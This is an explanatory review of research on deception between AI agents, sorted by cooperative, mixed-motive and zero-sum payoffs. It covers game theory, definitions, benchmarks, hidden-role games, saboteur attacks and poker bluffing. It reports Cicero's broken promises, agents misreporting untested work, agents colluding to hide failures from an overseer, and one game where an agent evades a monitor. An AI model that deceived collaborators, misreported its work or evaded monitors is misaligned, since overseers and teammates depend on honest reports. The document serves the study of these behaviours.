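# Where the Evidence on Deception Between AI Agents Comes From: Cooperative, Mixed-Motive and Zero-Sum Settings

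## Payoff structure and deception: the basic notions

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. Developers often run several agents together. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks such as MetaGPT, which assigns the roles of project manager, architect and developer to different agents. Agents in such a group rely on what the others tell them, so it matters whether and when they deceive one another.

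Most of the evidence comes from games. In *AI Deception*, an early survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) judged deception especially likely where developers train a system to win a game with a social element. Among the cases they collected, the poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding, and Cicero, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, promised support to a player it had already planned to attack. In games like these, one player gains from another's false belief. In a team of agents writing software together, no agent should gain this way, at least in principle, but researchers have studied such teams much less. How far the findings from games apply to these teams depends first on what each agent stands to gain.

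### Three payoff structures

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome. The payoff structure is how each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices, and it determines how far the players' interests agree.

A setting is cooperative, or common-interest, if all agents receive the same payoff at every outcome: u₁(a) = u₂(a) for every combination of actions a. Suppose two agents must save their halves of a dataset in the same format, and nobody cares which format it is. (In each cell, agent 1's payoff comes first.)

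| | Agent 2 uses format X | Agent 2 uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses format X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 uses format Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

At the other extreme, in a zero-sum setting, the payoffs add up to the same constant at every outcome: u₁(a) + u₂(a) = c. The constant need not be zero, since adding a fixed amount to an agent's payoff doesn't change its choices. For example, agent 1 hides a token in one of two boxes and agent 2 opens one of them.

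| | Agent 2 opens left | Agent 2 opens right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hides it left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Agent 1 hides it right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Between the two lie mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two agents from different firms might each decide whether to share data:

| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
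| Agent 1 withholds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding. Yet each does better by withholding, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers use these labels loosely. Hao and colleagues define a cooperative system as one that maximises a welfare function, such as a weighted sum of the members' individual payoffs, but a group can maximise such a sum while its members want quite different things. Their competitive class consists of "possibly zero-sum" games and includes GTBench, a benchmark of ten games. Some of these are negotiations, and two negotiators who would both lose from a failed deal are not in a zero-sum relation. In their mixed-motive class, an agent's payoff is α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff that the whole team shares. This reduces to the cooperative case at α = 0, while at α = 1 agents receive only their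 private payoffs, which may or may not conflict.

Games with teams are harder still to label. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves eliminate a villager each night, and by day everybody argues over whom to vote out. If only the team's victory counts, the game is zero-sum between the teams and cooperative within each team. No two players then have mixed motives towards each other, because they either win and lose together or want opposite results. Calling the whole game mixed-motive because it contains both cooperation and conflict would therefore be misleading.

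The cleanest solution is to classify each act of deception by the relation between the deceiver and the deceived. A werewolf who lies to a villager deceives in a zero-sum relation, while a villager who misleads another villager deceives in a cooperative one, which would be a much more surprising finding. The same rule covers collusion, in which agents work together against the interest of a third party. If three coding agents agree to hide a failure from their overseer (the person or system that supervises them), the relevant relation is the one between the agents and the overseer, not the one among the agents.

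In experiments with language models, the payoffs are often just sentences in a prompt, such as "you win if your team survives". A model may not act on those sentences, and it may have habits from training that aren't in the payoff table. The labels cooperative, mixed-motive and zero-sum therefore describe the task, and an experiment has to test whether the agent's behaviour follows the task's incentives.

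### When it pays to tell the truth

Most communication between agents is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't in themselves lower the sender's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, called it a verbal confusion to think such messages are worthless because nothing stops the sender from lying. People act on the messages, and a listener who acts on a falsehood makes a mistake. If that mistake also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

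In a minimal example, the state of the world is A or B, with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends a message to a receiver, who sees only the message and must guess the state. The table lists both players' payoffs, the sender's first, for two versions of the game.

| True state | Shared payoffs: receiver guesses A | Shared payoffs: receiver guesses B | Opposed payoffs: receiver guesses A | Opposed payoffs: receiver guesses B |
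|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

With shared payoffs, if the sender reports the truth and the receiver believes it, both get 1 every time. A sender who switched to lying would get 0, and a receiver who switched to ignoring the messages would get 1/2 on average. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

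When payoffs are opposed, the same arrangement no longer conveys information. If the receiver believes the messages, the sender does best to lie every time. A receiver who expects this does best to assume the opposite of each message, and then the sender does best to tell the truth. Their strategies are stable only when the messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver has to guess, which makes it right half the time. Game theorists call this babbling. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, gives the general result that in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, both sides get the payoffs they would get from babbling. The sender therefore fools a rational receiver no more often than the receiver would be wrong by guessing. When an AI player talks its opponents into a mistake in such a game, part of the explanation is that the opponents were too credulous.

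Talk can fail even when interests are only partly opposed. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not. Sally wants the demanding job either way. The two agree when she is able, so the relation is mixed-motive, but she would claim to be able in any case, which makes her claim uninformative. Talk can also succeed when payoffs differ. In another version, Sally and Rayco value a good match by different amounts, but both prefer the right job to the wrong one whatever her ability, so honesty is an equilibrium.

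Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests can conflict to varying degrees. In the standard textbook version, which Wolitzky sets out, the state θ can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The receiver picks an action a and wants it to match the state, with a loss of (θ − a)². The sender wants the action to be a little higher than the state, with a loss of (θ + b − a)². Both sides know b, the sender's bias. Let b be 1/20.

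Exact reports cannot survive even this small bias. If the receiver took reports at face value, a sender who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. If the receiver then subtracted 0.05 from everything, the sender would add 0.10, and so on. Vague reports can survive, because the only exaggeration on offer may be too big to be tempting. The sender says merely which interval the state lies in, and the receiver answers with the interval's midpoint. For this to hold together, a sender whose state falls exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two answers. Writing the borders as θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to 1, that condition works out as

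θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 1/5. With three intervals, the lengths x, x + 1/5 and x + 2/5 must add up to 1, so x = 2/15 and the borders lie at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would require 4x + 6/5 = 1, and x would be negative. The receiver can thus distinguish at most three messages, in effect "low", "middle" and "high", and answers them with 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

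The messages still carry a good deal of information, reducing the receiver's expected loss from about 0.083 with no communication to about 0.016. As the bias shrinks towards zero, the messages can become arbitrarily precise, while at b = 1/4 or above only babbling is possible. The vagueness also hurts the sender, whose expected loss is the receiver's plus b², or about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth.

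None of the three messages is false. A sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's ends up being vague rather than lying if the receiver understands the sender's bias. An outright lie works only if the receiver misjudges the sender. Such misjudgment is fairly common among people. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and question one another less, than the theory recommends. Language models may not be any more suspicious than people are.

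When b is zero, sender and receiver have the same loss, so the sender can gain nothing from the receiver holding a false belief. Agents with fully shared goals should therefore have no motive to mislead each other, and the evidence from cooperative settings can be compared with this prediction.

The prediction concerns only motives, so it does not rule out mistakes. It also does not guarantee good communication. Babbling remains an equilibrium even with shared payoffs, because nobody has a reason to speak carefully if nobody listens. The prediction also assumes that the receiver responds sensibly to the truth. An agent whose teammate abandons a sound plan at the slightest warning could serve their common goal by withholding a minor warning. Finally, the agents must actually share goals. Two agents on one project whose developer scores each of them separately are playing a mixed-motive game,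 even if their instructions describe it as cooperative.

### What counts as deception

In the broadest sense, deception is causing or maintaining a false belief in another party. Definitions differ on whether it must also serve a purpose and whether the deceiver must know the belief is false.

Park and colleagues define deception functionally, by what a system does. On their account, a system deceives if it systematically induces false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than telling the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals, as long as that outcome explains why its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs.

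Other authors have drawn this boundary both more narrowly and more broadly. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), refers to false beliefs that secure "self-beneficial outcomes", which would exclude an agent that misleads for somebody else's benefit. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say they follow Park and colleagues but drop the clause about outcomes, so that any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs qualifies. They then separate behavioral deception, a side effect of training, from strategic deception, for which they require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis.

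The intentional definition comes from work on causal games, which are diagrams of who knows what, who decides what and how the payoffs depend on those decisions. Francis Rhys Ward developed it with other co-authors, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose another policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

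Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. T sees whether S defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending, but if it retreated honestly, T would attack and S would get only 1. The weak S meets all three conditions: it defends in order to influence T, since it would rather retreat and get 3 if T were certain not to attack; T acts as though S were strong; and S does not believe that it is strong, in the behavioural sense, since it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

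A weak S that defends is bluffing, like a poker player who bets on a weak hand. Both definitions count bluffs as deception, even when the rules allow them and every player expects them. Park and colleagues, for example, include Pluribus's bluffs in poker. Anyone who thinks of beliefs as probabilities may still object that "deceived" is too strong a word for T, who correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance that S is strong and loses in the other 10 per cent of cases. The causal definition treats this estimate as a plain belief that S is strong, because T acts on it.

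Definitions of deception disagree about hallucinated reports. Suppose a coding agent tells its teammate that all the tests passed when it never ran them, because its training made that the likely next sentence. Shi and colleagues count this as behavioral deception if the pattern is systematic. Park and colleagues exclude accidental confabulation but include sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They may therefore count the false report as deception if training rewarded cheerful reports over accurate ones, though a single instance is not enough to decide. Under the intentional definition, the agent deceived its teammate only if it wrote the sentence to affect what the teammate did next. If it would have written the same thing with the teammate's decision already fixed, it did not deceive. If it goes on to act as though the tests had passed, and would have acted differently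 had it seen them fail, it believes its own report and is mistaken rather than deceptive. Experiments seldom establish any of this, so a neutral term is useful. Misreporting means giving another agent or a supervisor a false account of facts, work done or intentions, whatever the cause.

Silence is harder to classify as deception. An agent might find a supply of some scarce resource, say nothing, and let the others search elsewhere. "Maintaining" a false belief describes this better than "inducing" one, because the others may have held the belief already. The intentional definition can cover silence, since keeping quiet is also a choice of policy, but only if the others act as though there were nothing to find, because ignorance alone is not a false belief. An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), avoids this difficulty with a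 functional test that compares what the target does with what it would have done had it seen the truth. If the behaviour differs, and the other agent's influence over the target would vanish once the target could see the truth for itself, that agent has an incentive to deceive. The test covers falsehoods, omissions, and even cases where an agent blocks access to information that it does not have itself.

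Shi and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of human deception, distinguish three ways of misleading. Suppose an agent ran 10 of 40 tests and all 10 passed. If it reports "All 40 tests passed", that is fabrication, or saying something false. If it hands over the code as finished without mentioning the 30 tests it skipped, that is omission, or withholding something relevant. If it reports "Every test I ran passed", the statement is true but leaves much the same wrong impression. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion, though misleading framing is a plainer name.

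Most existing benchmarks concentrate on fabrication, which fact-checking can catch, unlike omission or misleading framing. Scoring an omission requires deciding what the agent should have said, and scoring a misleading framing requires judging what the listener would infer. Shi (2026) encountered this difficulty in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, after placing language-model agents in a resource-gathering simulation where they could talk freely. The deception the agents planned in advance took the form of strategic silence, so a method that classifies messages one by one had no message to classify.

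## How the studies are distributed, and why

A literature search found no census that sorts studies of deception between AI agents by payoff structure, though one may exist. Hao and colleagues use such a classification, but for multi-agent systems in general. Two counts from 2026 come closest, one of benchmarks and one of games. Together with the designs of individual studies, they give a rough picture of where there is much evidence and where there is little.

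### Two counts and their limits

Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks by what each deception is about, how it misleads, whom it misleads, and whether there is evidence of a strategy behind it. In their full coding, 49 benchmarks test fabrication and ten test omission. The exception on fabrication is AbstentionBench, which is coded under omission alone. The percentages in their summary are accurate to within a benchmark or so, with fabrication at 100 per cent and omission at 18 per cent. The summary also lists three benchmarks that touch on misleading framing, none as its main subject, and puts behavioral deception, the kind without an evident strategy, at 58 per cent. The largest group, 21 benchmarks, checks factual claims about the world, as research on hallucination traditionally does.

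This is good evidence that tests of language models concentrate on false statements, but much weaker evidence about agents that deceive one another. Shi and colleagues distinguish three targets of deception, users (76 per cent of benchmarks), evaluators (16 per cent) and developers (6 per cent), and have no category for other agents. Three of the benchmarks come from multiplayer games: Cicero's Diplomacy matches, the bargaining platform NegotiationArena, and WOLF, a version of Werewolf. Shi and colleagues count all three as deception of users, although a deceiver in these games misleads fellow players.

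The coding also has a gap that the percentages don't show. All three game-based benchmarks are classed as strategic deception, and all involve players with conflicting interests. The behavioral benchmarks, on hallucination, overconfidence, sycophancy and similar behaviors, concern what a model tells a person or an examiner. None of them covers an agent that misinforms a teammate by mistake or out of habit, the kind of falsehood one would most expect in a group with shared goals.

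The other count comes from *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), which describes a system that alters text games to bring out a chosen behaviour in a language model. The system's catalogue has 135 games. More than half come from TextArena, a general collection, and 21 come from *SocialGym* (2026), a set of multiplayer games for testing social intelligence.

| Source | Games | Main character |
|---|---|---|
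| TextArena | 75 | Wide range, with many word games and puzzles; 28 per cent allow communication |
| OpenSpiel | 21 | Mostly two-player games with simultaneous choices, and bargaining |
| *SocialGym* | 21 | Mostly competitive, with much talk, voting, elimination and hidden roles |
| Fig's own games | 15 | Classical mixed-motive games and variants, on resources, contracts and sanctions |
| AvalonBench, Cicero, LLMafia | 3 | One game each |

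The total overstates the variety because it counts variants of the same game separately. Gu and colleagues group the games into 103 families. Many of the games also give players little opportunity to lie. If only 28 per cent of the TextArena games allow communication, players in the other 54 can mislead each other only through their moves.

Gu and colleagues deliberately left out purely cooperative games because, they explain, other projects such as Overcooked-AI and Collab-Overcooked have already covered games with shared goals and public information. This exclusion is a fairly small loss for the study of deception, since players who can all see the same things have little to misreport except their intentions. Games that combine shared goals with private information are more relevant, and the catalogue includes at least one, the Lewis signaling game, which is essentially the shared-payoff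 version of the sender and receiver game described earlier. In one adaptation, however, Gu and colleagues add a monitor that penalises the sender for messages that depend on the state. The game then tests whether an agent will coordinate with its partner while evading the monitor, rather than whether it will be honest with that partner.

Three more games fall outside the usual classes because each player's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do. These games, which include Claims Processing and Dispatch Accuracy, look more like office work than a contest. In Dispatch Accuracy, the stated objective is to report the current reading, but the score rewards reporting the previous one, so an agent can have a reason to misreport even without an opponent.

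A catalogue like this lists the games available to researchers, but it cannot show how often they have used each one to study deception or what they found.

### A map by payoff and origin

Studies also differ in where the deception comes from. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, some players secretly belong to an opposing side, and their role requires them to deceive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill off the crew of a spaceship. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) uses Avalon, in which a secret minority tries to make the group's missions fail. The same agents play repeatedly and have memories of earlier games. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) uses Werewolf but alters the goal of a single player.

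Other experimenters permit deception without requiring it, or never mention it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) does both, comparing bidding agents whose instructions allow deception with agents whose instructions don't mention it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models choose an action after a public announcement and may or may not act as announced. Deception is also unprompted in Shi's resource-gathering simulation, where the prompts never refer to deception, honesty or strategy. The simulation has three versions, in which the agents' goals are aligned, mixed or competitive.

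| Setting | Assigned or planted | Permitted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Avalon); *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Among Us); Fauchard and colleagues (Werewolf) | Pluribus (poker) | — |
| Mixed-motive | — | Cicero (Diplomacy); *Evolving Deception*, deception allowed | *Evolving Deception*, deception not mentioned; *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*; Shi, mixed and competitive goals |
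| Cooperative | Saboteur studies that Fauchard and colleagues review | — | Shi, aligned goals |

The table covers only the studies named so far, and a dash means that none of them falls in that cell. Fig is missing because Gu and colleagues change the payoffs, opponents and instructions between scenarios, so it falls in several cells.

Some placements are debatable. Rival bidders are in a zero-sum relation, but bidding appears in the middle row because a bidder and a buyer can both gain from a good deal. Shi's competitive agents appear there too, because they still depend on a settlement that all of them supply. The top right cell is empty partly by definition, since bluffing is part of poker and "unprompted" hardly applies to it.

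The planted saboteur's placement matters most. The saboteur is in the cooperative row because the team's task is cooperative, but it would belong in the top row with the werewolves if the rows were based on the relation between deceiver and deceived.

### Are cooperative settings neglected?

Fauchard and colleagues argue that research on attacks against groups of agents has overlooked environments that are not fully cooperative, and that the defences it has produced all assume a team with a common objective. One could conclude the opposite from the bottom row, that researchers have neglected cooperative settings.

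In many studies, researchers take a team of agents that solves a task together, turn one member against the rest, and measure how much worse the team does. In a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues, malicious agents hid their intentions while trying to weaken the team's collaboration on standard benchmarks. Other researchers tampered with the messages that agents exchange, or with outside material that the agents read. According to Fauchard and colleagues, a single agent can quickly spread misleading information through the whole system, and such attacks also make teams slower and more expensive to run.

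The proposed defences, which include scores for each agent's credibility and explicit safety instructions in the prompts, reduce the damage. But Peigné and colleagues reported in 2025 that these defences can also weaken collaboration, because the agents stop trusting each other. This trade-off makes sense if saboteurs are common but not if they are rare.

In saboteur studies, the experimenter supplies the deceiver, so the results measure how much harm one deceptive agent does once it is present, not how often agents deceive their teams in actual use. Suppose, for illustration, that a saboteur cuts the share of tasks a team solves from 80 to 60 per cent. The average loss in actual use would be those 20 points multiplied by the probability that some agent misleads its team in this way. That is 10 points if the probability is 1 in 2, but 0.02 points if it is 1 in 1,000.

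Shi makes a similar criticism of hidden-role games. All the deception in them comes from agents instructed to deceive, so the games test whether agents can deceive but not whether they are inclined to. Other studies, on signaling games, negotiation, auctions and social dilemmas, let agents choose whether to deceive. But the experimenters spell out the payoffs, so it is hard to tell whether the behaviour comes from the agents or the set-up. Shi believes the simulation is the first test of emergent deception in a group of language models with neither assigned adversaries nor explicit payoffs.

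Fauchard and colleagues, like Shi, have an interest in describing their own area as neglected. Their complaints are nevertheless compatible, because research on unprompted deception in cooperative teams is scarce. Attack and defence research uses cooperative tasks but brings in deceivers from outside. Research on games studies agents with their own reasons to deceive, but mostly gives them opponents. Gu and colleagues' remark that others have covered cooperative games well is consistent with this, since Overcooked-AI and its successors concern how well partners coordinate rather than whether they tell each other the truth.

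### Why the coverage is uneven

Researchers cite control as a reason for using games. Gu and colleagues say they chose games because they are more controllable than realistic environments, and Fauchard and colleagues describe hidden-role games as realistic yet controlled. Much of this control comes from having a record of the truth. A program that runs Werewolf has a record of who the werewolves are. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an agent counts as lying if its action differs from the one it announced, and since the payoffs are fixed, a program can list the opportunities for deception before any model has played. A transcript of an ordinary business conversation contains no comparable information.

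This reason is documented, but it explains only part of the skew. Knowing that a statement is false does not establish that anybody believed it, or that the speaker meant them to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* evaluates one model per scenario, so there is no live counterpart to deceive, and a judge has to rate how aware the model was of deceiving from its reasoning. Even in Fig's games, two human reviewers disagreed on 3 of 20 catalogue cases about whether a model had attempted the behaviour. Cooperative work can also supply ground truth. If a coding agent tells its teammate that the tests passed, the claim can be checked against the log of the test run. The need for ground truth is therefore a good reason to prefer artificial environments to natural conversation, but a weak reason to include an opponent in them.

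Theory may explain why studies of deception tend to include an opponent. It predicts that agents with shared goals have no motive to deceive each other, so a researcher who hopes to observe deception will look at other settings. The prediction is well documented, but it is an inference that it guided researchers' choices.

Definitions may have had the same effect, though this is also an inference. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* counts behavior as deception only if it benefits the deceiver, and it treats hallucination as a separate problem, a lack of capability that needs different remedies. Under that definition, an agent that misinforms a teammate and gains nothing from it has only hallucinated. Some of the missing evidence about cooperative teams may therefore already exist in research on hallucination and reliability that doesn't use the word "deception".

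Neither the theory nor the definition rules out deception among teammates. A sender who shares a reward with the receiver gains whenever the team gains, so a lie told to help the team could meet the survey's condition. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning, or training by reward, promoted deceptive signals in cooperative games. Shi found deceptive messages among agents with aligned goals. These findings are a reason to test the prediction rather than assume it.

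Convenience is easier to document. Gu and colleagues took 120 of their 135 games from other people's work. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* extends AvalonBench, a 2023 benchmark that focused on single games against rule-based opponents and is also in the Fig catalogue. Fauchard and colleagues used Werewolf Arena, an open-source version of the game. Many of these games began as entertainment or as textbook illustrations of conflict. *SocialGym*, for instance, takes the special roles in its Werewolf game from a published edition, models the eliminations in Survivor on a television show, and adds standard games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Because party games usually have a winner and textbook dilemmas involve a conflict, researchers who borrow them will probably end up with opposed interests whether they want them or not.

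But researchers who borrow a game can change its payoffs. *SocialGym*'s version of Dead Last drops several penalties from the original and requires a strict majority to eliminate anyone, so that players must form coalitions. It also replaces the original two-player showdown with an ending in which three survivors share 100 points only if all three propose the same split. Researchers who can change the scoring this much could also have all players share one score. Cooperative environments such as Overcooked-AI are already available too, although one where all information is public would need some private facts before it could test honesty. Convenience therefore better explains why studies reuse the same few games than why they rarely use shared-goal versions.

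Shi and colleagues acknowledge that omissions are difficult to score, which could matter more in teams than in games. If agents with shared goals mislead each other mainly by leaving things out, this difficulty would hide cooperative deception in particular. That is an inference, but the benchmark coding supports it slightly. Four of the 50 benchmarks involve dealings with a counterpart: the three games and OpenDeception, which simulates open-ended interactions. Three of these four cover omission, compared with seven of the other 46. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with omission being easier to score where a player has something definite to hide.

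Researchers can still score omissions without an opponent. AbstentionBench tests on 20 datasets whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer. Shi and colleagues suggest that any benchmark of factual claims could have a parallel version that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts. In Shi's simulation, each agent has a log of what it has discovered, and its messages can be judged against that log. Researchers could build the same kind of log into a cooperative task, though this would take extra work.

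Another suggested reason, also an inference, is that companies keep the records of their deployed agents private. Shi mentions two kinds of systems already in production: coding assistants that review one another's output, and agents that negotiate and buy things for users. But Shi leaves production systems outside the scope of the thesis and does not attribute this to a lack of access. Shi and colleagues list communication between agents, and deception that appears only in deployment, as research priorities, but they also do not say what has held this research back. Such records would contain customers' code, prices and correspondence, so companies would have reason not to release them.

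Private company records would explain why outsiders don't know how often agents misreport in actual use, but not why there are few controlled experiments on cooperative teams. Researchers don't need those records to run such experiments. They can assemble a team with a framework such as MetaGPT, give it ordinary work and record every message. Gu and colleagues also point to Gram, a tool that tests models for sabotage in simulated deployments.

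The least documented reason is that null results are rarely published. An experiment in which teammates tell each other the truth confirms what theory predicts and may look too obvious to write up, whereas one in which they deceive each other is surprising and easy to publish. This is a guess based on how scientific publishing tends to work, and related research does include null results. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues that found no concerning levels of stealth or situational awareness in the frontier models of the time, and Gu and colleagues report that their interventions failed to increase covert coordination. But Phuong and colleagues were testing for a danger that many people took seriously, and the covert coordination result is one of six in its paper. A paper devoted to a team that behaved as expected would be harder to publish.

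If such unpublished results exist, the few published cases of deception among agents with shared goals would make it look more common than it is. Those cases would still prove that it can happen, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

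## Bluffing and hiding: poker and hide-and-seek

The AI agents that played poker, and those that played hide-and-seek in a 2019 OpenAI experiment, had no language, so they couldn't tell a lie or make a promise. They could only bet and fold, or run around and push objects. Whether such agents can deceive depends partly on how they keep the truth from their opponents. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) cites the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who define deception as the distortion of perceived reality and divide it into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". Betting heavily on a weak hand is an example of the first, and hiding behind a curtain is an example of the second. Bell and Whaley count both as deception, but stricter definitions may not.

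### Why good poker requires bluffing

A simplified final round of poker shows how bluffing arises. The pot holds 100 chips. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet 100 chips or check, which here means comparing hands without a bet. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in another 100 chips. If the opponent calls, the better hand wins all the chips.

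The bettor should always bet a winning hand. How often to bet a losing one depends on the opponent's options. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction q of all bets are bluffs, calling gains 200q − 100(1 − q) on average, which is zero when q is 1/3. At that point the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. For a pot P and a bet B, the condition is

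(P + B)q − B(1 − q) = 0, so q = B/(P + 2B).

The right fraction is a quarter for a bet of half the pot, a third for a bet the size of the pot, and two fifths for a bet of twice the pot.

The bettor loses by departing from this fraction in either direction, provided the opponent responds well:

| Bluffs with losing hands | Share of bets that are bluffs | Opponent's best response | Bettor's average gain |
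|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Always fold | 50 |
| Half the time | 1/3 | Either | 75 |
| Always | 1/2 | Always call | 50 |

For the bettor's strategy to be stable too, the opponent must call half the time. A bluff then wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100, so on average it earns nothing, the same as checking. The bettor's extra 25 chips come from the winning hands, which a sensible opponent would never call if the bettor never bluffed.

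A bettor doesn't need a theory of the opponent's mind to work out how often to bluff. The calculation uses the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the odds of holding each hand, not a guess about what this particular opponent believes. At the right frequency, the bettor wins the same amount on average whether the opponent calls or folds.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs that played this way in full-scale poker. Libratus played heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) calls bluffing a necessary feature of any competitive strategy, but Brown and Sandholm didn't program any bluffs. Both programs learned from self-play, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation.

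The learning program starts by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have won. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the action's regret, and in later hands it chooses actions with higher regret more often. In the simplified round above, a copy that folds too readily would make bluffing profitable, so bluffs would become more common until calling became profitable. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies used during training converges to an equilibrium, which in poker includes bluffing.

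Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for any program to visit. Libratus therefore solved a coarser version of the game in advance and worked out a finer strategy for the later betting rounds during play. Overnight, it also computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. But it made almost no attempt to exploit their mistakes, because a player who departs from equilibrium to punish a weakness becomes exploitable in turn. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.)

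Pluribus extended the approach to six players, where it no longer guarantees an equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against tables of five professionals. The standard error was 2.5, so the result is much less certain than Libratus's. Pluribus's basic strategy took 12,400 core hours to compute, compared with the roughly 15 million that Fortune (2019) reported for Libratus. Libratus was the first to reach superhuman play in heads-up poker, although Park and colleagues credit Pluribus.

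Before it acts, Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances its play across all of them, and then plays the hand it has. If it bet only with the best hand, opponents would know to fold. To balance its play, it tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand, which is in effect what an observer who knew its strategy could infer about its cards. This is the closest Pluribus comes to modelling anyone's beliefs, and it does not represent what a particular opponent has actually concluded. Pluribus does not adapt its strategy to its opponents, so it bluffs no more against a timid player than against a suspicious one.

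### Whether a bluff deceives

Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* quotes Brown as saying that Pluribus focuses on being unpredictable, and adds that the AI doesn't see bluffing as a lie. This is true because nothing in the program represents lies, but neither of the main definitions of deception requires the deceiver to have a concept of lying.

Park and colleagues define deception only by what a system does. They count Pluribus as deceptive based on a video in which it bets heavily without the best cards and the other players fold. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* also counts poker bluffs as deception, although it describes bluffing as exaggerating one's capabilities.

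Both definitions require a false belief, and as in Sahbane and colleagues' war game, it is doubtful whether there is one. In the simplified round, the opponent initially thinks the bettor has a winning hand with probability 1/2. A bet raises this to 2/3. If the bettor is bluffing, the bet has moved the opponent's estimate away from the truth. Over many hands, however, the opponent still learns from the betting, though less than from an honest strategy. A bet comes from a winning hand twice as often as from a losing one, and a check always means a losing hand. Park and colleagues' verdict therefore depends on judging the bluffs separately from the other bets.

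Under the intentional definition, agents' beliefs are inferred from their behaviour. An opponent who folds to a bluff acts as though the bettor had a winning hand, and so counts as holding a false belief. An opponent who calls doesn't count as holding that belief, so a called bluff isn't deception under this definition. The definition also requires that the bettor not believe the hand is a winner. The bettor meets this requirement because it bets every winning hand but only half its losing ones.

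Intention is harder to establish. The test is whether the bettor would have been willing to act differently if the opponent were going to fold anyway. At the exact equilibrium, a bettor with a losing hand earns the same by checking as by bluffing, so it would be willing to check whatever the opponent did, and the test can't show that it bluffs to make the opponent fold. If opponents fold slightly too often, the extra folds make bluffing strictly better than checking, so the intentional definition fits a bluff best against opponents who make this mistake.

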